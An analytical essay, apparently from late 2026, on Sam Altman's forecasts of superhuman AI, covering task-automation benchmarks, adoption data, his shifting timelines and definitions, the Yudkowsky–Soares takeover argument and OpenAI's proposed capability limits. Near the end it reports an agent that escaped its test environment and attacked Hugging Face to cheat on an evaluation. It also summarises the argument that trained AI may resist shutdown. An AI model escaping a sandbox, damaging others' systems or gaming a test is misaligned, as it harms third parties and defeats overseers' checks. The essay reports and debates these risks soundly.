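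Acemoglu's inputs are outdated. The 20 percent reflects what people thought language models could do in 2023, before AI could work through a long project on its own. The 23 percent reflects the cost of vision systems that engineers had to adapt for each employer, whereas an office can start using a general chatbot immediately. The 27 percent comes from people using chatbots as assistants, not from AI doing the whole task. Updating any of these would probably raise the estimate.

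In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks in the near term, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He argued that most research on AI and productivity uses easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy, and that huge gains would need "something close to AGI". His point about easy tasks is good, but it is odd that his estimate stayed the same after two years in which AI improved so much.

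### What AI can do when people test it

In the same week as the interview, OpenAI released a test called GDPval, which may be one reason Altman was thinking in terms of tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Graders compared a model's output with a professional's, and the score is how often the model won or tied.

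GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7 percent, and GPT-5 scored nearly three times that, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In later results, several models passed 50 percent, the point at which AI roughly matches the experts, and the best reached about 74 percent.

This does not mean that AI can do 74 percent of the work in those occupations. The tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while much of a real job is finding out what the instructions should be. OpenAI acknowledged this and promised tests that cover more industries and involve more back-and-forth.

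The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), a month after the interview, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

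By coincidence, 41.3 percent is just above Altman's range. But freelance projects that people can finish on a computer are a small part of the economy and unusually well suited to AI, since they involve no physical work such as nursing or plumbing. The index makes Acemoglu's 5 percent look much too low as an estimate of what AI could do, though his estimate also depends on what employers find worth paying for. Costs are changing too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 steps per GDPval task, against 45 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although fewer steps do not necessarily mean lower costs.

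### How much of it people use

Adoption is well behind. The main American figures for 2026 are:

- **Businesses.** A quarter use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms it is more than 60 percent.
- **Employees.** In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent use it daily.
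- **Profits.** In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before.

None of these figures measures the share of tasks AI does, but Gallup's allow a rough estimate. If everyone in the 53 percent, including people who use a chatbot only twice a year, gave 40 percent of their tasks to AI, it would do about 21 percent of all employees' tasks. If only the daily users did so, the share would be about 6 percent. These estimates leave out tasks that AI does with no employee involved, such as answering customers' routine questions, but those are unlikely to raise the total to 30 percent.

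Anthropic is probably close to the upper limit of what any company does with AI today. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) took that figure from a securities filing. It measures AI's share of the code written that month, not its share of the work programmers used to do. The filing also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers still typed as much as they did then, AI would be writing 98 percent of the code without having replaced any of their typing. In fact, they increasingly direct and review instead of typing. But most of this code is work that nobody would have done in 2025, and Altman was talking about tasks that people already did.

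A better comparison comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the figure could easily be off. But if the figure is about right, even a leading AI company was still slightly below the range that Altman imagined for the whole economy.

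### What would settle it

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues come closest to the right measure. They asked a nationally representative sample of American workers how they use generative AI in their jobs, and linked the answers to detailed tasks. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. Estimates of what AI could do, like the one in Acemoglu's first step, explained only some of the differences in use.

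Even this survey doesn't measure Altman's percentage, because it counts both someone who uses AI to draft half a report and someone who lets it write the whole report as users. To check his claim, researchers would need a fixed list of the tasks people did in September 2025, weighted by hours or wages, and an estimate of how much of each task AI now does. They would also need employers' records, because a survey of workers would miss tasks that AI does entirely.

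Until someone does this, the wider economy offers an indirect check. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. If cognitive work makes up two-thirds of all tasks, that is about a third of the total, within Altman's range. In this scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Altman sounded much calmer in Berlin, perhaps because he had a slower change in mind, which would give people more time to find other work. By March 2026 he was warning of "a painful adjustment", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

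The American economy shows nothing like this yet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found only small effects on jobs and productivity, and attributed the recent rise in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas was more optimistic and saw signs of gains from AI in official figures that statisticians had revised upwards by March 2026, though even these gains are only starting to show.

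## Altman's dates and warnings before and after the interview

Altman had been writing about AI overtaking people for ten years before the Berlin interview, and since 2023 he has put dates on it. Those dates have mostly moved earlier. The Berlin forecast is an exception, because he gave a fairly late date for a standard that is fairly easy to meet.

### The forecasts before Berlin

At first Altman gave no dates of his own. In a February 2015 blog post, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In "The Merge", a December 2017 post, he repeated guesses he had heard in Silicon Valley about when people would either merge with machines or be overtaken by them. Most fell between 2025 and 2075.

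Altman first gave a real timeframe in May 2023, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023.

On 23 September 2024 he published "The Intelligence Age", an essay with his best-known date. He wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Counting from that day, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030 and 3,000 days on 10 December 2032. (A single thousand would end in June 2027, but nobody calls that a few.)

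He became more confident in January 2025. In "Reflections", another blog post, he wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. He also told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. In August, seven weeks before Berlin, the YouTube interviewer Cleo Abram relayed a question from Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, about which year a language model would make a significant scientific discovery. According to the transcript by The Singju Post (2025), Altman bet that by late 2027 most people would agree that AI had made one.

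Collison had ruled out mathematics and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't win Altman this bet. Altman had still used mathematics as his example, guessing that a significant new theorem takes a top mathematician about a thousand hours. He still needs a discovery in physics, biology or some other science by the end of 2027. He told Abram that much of science requires new instruments and experiments, which take time however clever the AI is.

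| Said in | What would arrive | By when | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI better than experts in most fields | May 2033 | "Conceivable" |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | March 2030 to December 2032 | "Possible" |
| January 2025 | AGI | January 2029 | "Probably" |
| June 2025 | Novel insights | 2026 | "Likely" |
| August 2025 | A significant discovery outside mathematics | Late 2027 | "I would bet" |
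| September 2025, Berlin | Models that do what people cannot | 2030 | "Very surprised" if not |
| October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal |
| February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | About 2028 | "May" |
| August 2026 | AGI, inside OpenAI | End of 2026 | Expected |

### Whether Berlin was his boldest forecast

Fortune (2025) called the Berlin remarks Altman's "boldest prediction yet about when AI will surpass human intelligence". Quiroz-Gutierrez softened this slightly in the June 2026 version to something like "possibly his boldest".

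Altman had made a bolder forecast in January 2025 than the one he made that September. He predicted AGI by early 2029, which is sooner, and AGI is harder to build than a model that does some things people can't. His bet with Abram also had an earlier deadline. "The Intelligence Age" had already put superintelligence at March 2030, on its shortest natural reading, a year before he came to Berlin.

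Fortune has a case if boldness means confidence. Altman had called superintelligence in a few thousand days "possible", whereas in Berlin he said he would be very surprised to be wrong. But he could sound surer in Berlin because he was making a weaker claim, so his forecast had not become more ambitious.

### The forecasts after Berlin

In a livestream at the end of October 2025, five weeks after the interview, Altman said OpenAI's internal goals were to have an AI system that could do the job of a research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail. "Intern" is too vague for anyone outside the company to judge whether it met the first goal. The second matters more because of how Altman defined superintelligence. That August, he told Abram that a system would feel like superintelligence to him if it did better AI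 research than OpenAI's whole research team and also ran the company better than he could. An automated researcher would be a big step towards meeting the first condition, and OpenAI's target date for it was two years before his Berlin deadline.

OpenAI was more cautious about science in a November 2025 blog post. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The forecast was about two years too conservative for mathematics.

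In February 2026, Altman told an AI summit in New Delhi that the world might be only a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence. He said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Around the same time, he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". According to techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, he took this back a few days later, saying he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs.

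He has been just as loose with "singularity", the supposed point after which AI advances too fast for people to foresee or follow. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By December he was placing it in the future. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "we are on the eve of the singularity". These three statements can't all be true in that order, so they are better read as expressions of mood than as forecasts.

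In August 2026, Altman's answers about timelines depended on what he was asked. He told TIME magazine that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of the year. That same month he told the podcaster David Senra that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* makes clear that this remark was about businesses. He had expected disruption to come quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but it didn't, because people keep buying from the same companies and doing things the way they always have. The two statements are compatible, and the low adoption figures for 2026 support the second.

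### Whether the dates moved or the definitions did

Altman moved his outer limit for AI well beyond experts from 2033, in the 2023 post, to between 2030 and 2032, and then to about 2028. That brought it five years closer in less than three years. He also moved his date for AGI from the end of Trump's term to the end of 2026.

The definition of superintelligence also changed. In August 2025, Altman's standard was demanding, requiring AI to outperform OpenAI's researchers and its chief executive. Seven weeks later he gave Burgard a much weaker one, AI that makes discoveries humans can't make on their own. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI returned to a harder standard, describing superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. Under that definition, Claude working alone would have to outperform a mathematician working with Claude. The Berlin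 definition is the weakest of the three, so "superintelligence by 2030" and "superintelligence by 2028" refer to different things.

A suspicious reader might say that Altman loosens the definition whenever a deadline approaches, which fits his AGI forecasts better than his superintelligence ones. The qualifier "internally" is convenient because outsiders can't inspect a model that OpenAI hasn't released. According to the September 2026 interview by Axios, he also told customers at a preview of GPT-6 Astra that a model inventing new things in a way that matters was "a very AGI-like thing", which is a much lower standard than the one in OpenAI's charter.

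### The question about ants

These dates matter much more if superintelligence is dangerous, and Burgard also asked about that. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares people under a superintelligence to ants under people. In POLITICO Magazine's English text, the comparison is that we don't think about whether to destroy an anthill: "We just do it if it's in our way." Burgard asked how afraid Altman was that AI would do the same to us.

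Altman began with his favourite answer to such questions, which he credited to Sutskever: he hoped AGI would treat humanity "like a loving parent". He then said that asking this treated AGI too much like a person. In the transcript on Dailymotion, he said he expected it to be "a tool that is enormously capable". Even without intentions, he said, such a tool could have side effects that people don't understand when they ask it to do something, so aligning it with human values was very important. But he said people would get to do that, and he didn't think AGI would treat humans like ants.

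These answers don't fit together very well, because a loving parent has intentions and a tool doesn't. More importantly, Altman concedes most of Yudkowsky's comparison in his remark about side effects, since a builder who flattens an anthill to put up a house has no intentions towards the ants. Altman had made this argument himself in his 2015 post, where he wrote that a superhuman machine needn't be evil to kill everyone, and that it would more probably not care about people either way and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal.

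Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had published the full case nine days before the interview, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "it's a tool" by arguing that companies don't build modern AI the way they build tools. Engineers write the training process, which adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can read and keeps whatever succeeds. They argue that training an AI to succeed at long, difficult tasks also trains it to get around obstacles. Whether such a system "really" wants anything doesn't matter, they say, any more than it matters to the loser whether a chess program really wants to win.

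Their answer to "we get to align it" is that training doesn't reliably give the system the intended goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and then invented calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to please people could pursue something that only coincided with pleasing people during training. Almost any such goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. As for the loving parent, parental love came from very particular evolutionary pressures, and they see no reason to expect a different process to produce it by luck.

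The central disagreement is whether people will get to learn from their mistakes with AI, and Altman thinks they will. In the Senra interview he argued that OpenAI had made more progress on safety than critics expected because it releases models to real users. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on AI too weak to take over. They argue that the methods must also work on an AI that could take over, and that if they fail then, nobody gets to try again. That is a good argument for not relying on today's successes, but it doesn't establish that the methods will fail. A series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last, might give plenty of warning. How much warning depends on how quickly AI improves, so Altman's steep forecasts weaken his own position more than he acknowledged in Berlin.

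In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, since the models were trying to finish a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. He's right about that, but the incident was still a small example of what concerns Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI that treats other people's property as an obstacle to a high score. Their argument doesn't require an AI that invents its own goals.

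A related worry of Altman's gets less attention: AI could come to dominate people without anyone intending it. He described this in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded weeks after the Berlin interview. If much of the world talks to the same model every day, he said, that model could gradually change what everybody believes.

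### From a social contract to limits

In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would get richer so fast that it could consider policies it never could before. He expected gradual change, writing that "We probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once". OpenAI sounded more worried in a November blog post, which Rediff (2025) quotes as saying that the transition might be very difficult and that it was possible "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change". In April 2026, Altman told Axios that superintelligence was close enough for America to need a new social contract on the scale of the New Deal. Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) warned that good outcomes were not guaranteed. TechRadar found the language of that document much softer than in "The Gentle Singularity", and thought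 AGI now sounded further away.

His warnings about AI itself became sharper after the Hugging Face breach. In August he admitted to TIME that "we clearly had some missteps as a company" (ThePrint, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, 2026). In September he told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would now set the pace. He addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises him as holding that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable.

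On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

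They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Any lab can calculate it, but later stages of training can make a model much better at hard tasks without improving this score. A lab might therefore stay under the ceiling while its models became far more capable.

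A week later, on the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, Altman said he worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same, without people doing the work. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him saying that his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high", and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had come to this view reluctantly. He didn't think the limits had to last forever, because he expected people to get smarter too.

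This is a change from 2025. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and was mostly pleased about it. He wrote, "We do not know how far beyond human-level intelligence we can go ..." Now he wants to agree in advance on how far to go. This is less of a change from 2023, when he, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the leading companies might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI's abilities.

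Critics found the new proposal empty. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman hadn't specified where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was sarcastic: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The sarcasm is a bit unfair, since a company that stops alone mostly hands the lead to its rivals, but Downes and Constantin are right that a limit has no effect until someone sets a number and inspects the labs.

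### Whether the forecasts serve OpenAI's fundraising

OpenAI needs an enormous amount of money, and predictions of superintelligence help to raise it. Altman came to Berlin almost directly from Abilene, Texas, where he had been promoting Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025 with a planned investment of $500 billion. He said the Abilene site was "just a small fraction of what we're building" and that even the full build-out wouldn't meet the demand for ChatGPT. Investors have reason to fund that construction only if AI keeps improving, and two days after his Abilene remarks, Altman told Burgard that progress would stay "extremely steep".

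No prominent critic seems to have made this charge about the Berlin interview, but people had been making it about Altman for some time. After "The Gentle Singularity", Fortune (2025) reported that some readers on social media accused him of "shameless hype". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the general case in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that promises of superintelligence and warnings about it both persuade the public that the products are immensely powerful. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, applies a similar suspicion to Anthropic, whose claims about AI speeding up its research came shortly before it sold shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, so the motive is stronger now than it was at the time of the interview.

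Bender and Hanna's argument largely rebuts a possible defense of Altman, that a salesman doesn't usually warn customers that his next product will be sobering. His promise to Axios of "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" is both a warning and an advertisement. Some of his calls for restraint would also bind his competitors. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week before their chief executives told the Security Council they were willing to slow down.

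Altman's actions that put OpenAI at some disadvantage are better evidence. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and the pause was under way when he spoke at the UN. Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost". He also told Senra that AI had not had its iPhone moment and that this was "mostly a product failure". That was an odd thing to volunteer two months after filing to sell shares, because it could discourage investors.

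The results in mathematics are even better evidence, but only about whether Altman was right, since a self-serving forecast can still be correct. He and OpenAI have lately been too cautious in forecasting what AI would be able to do. They have been too optimistic about how quickly businesses would change, which is what investors are paying for.
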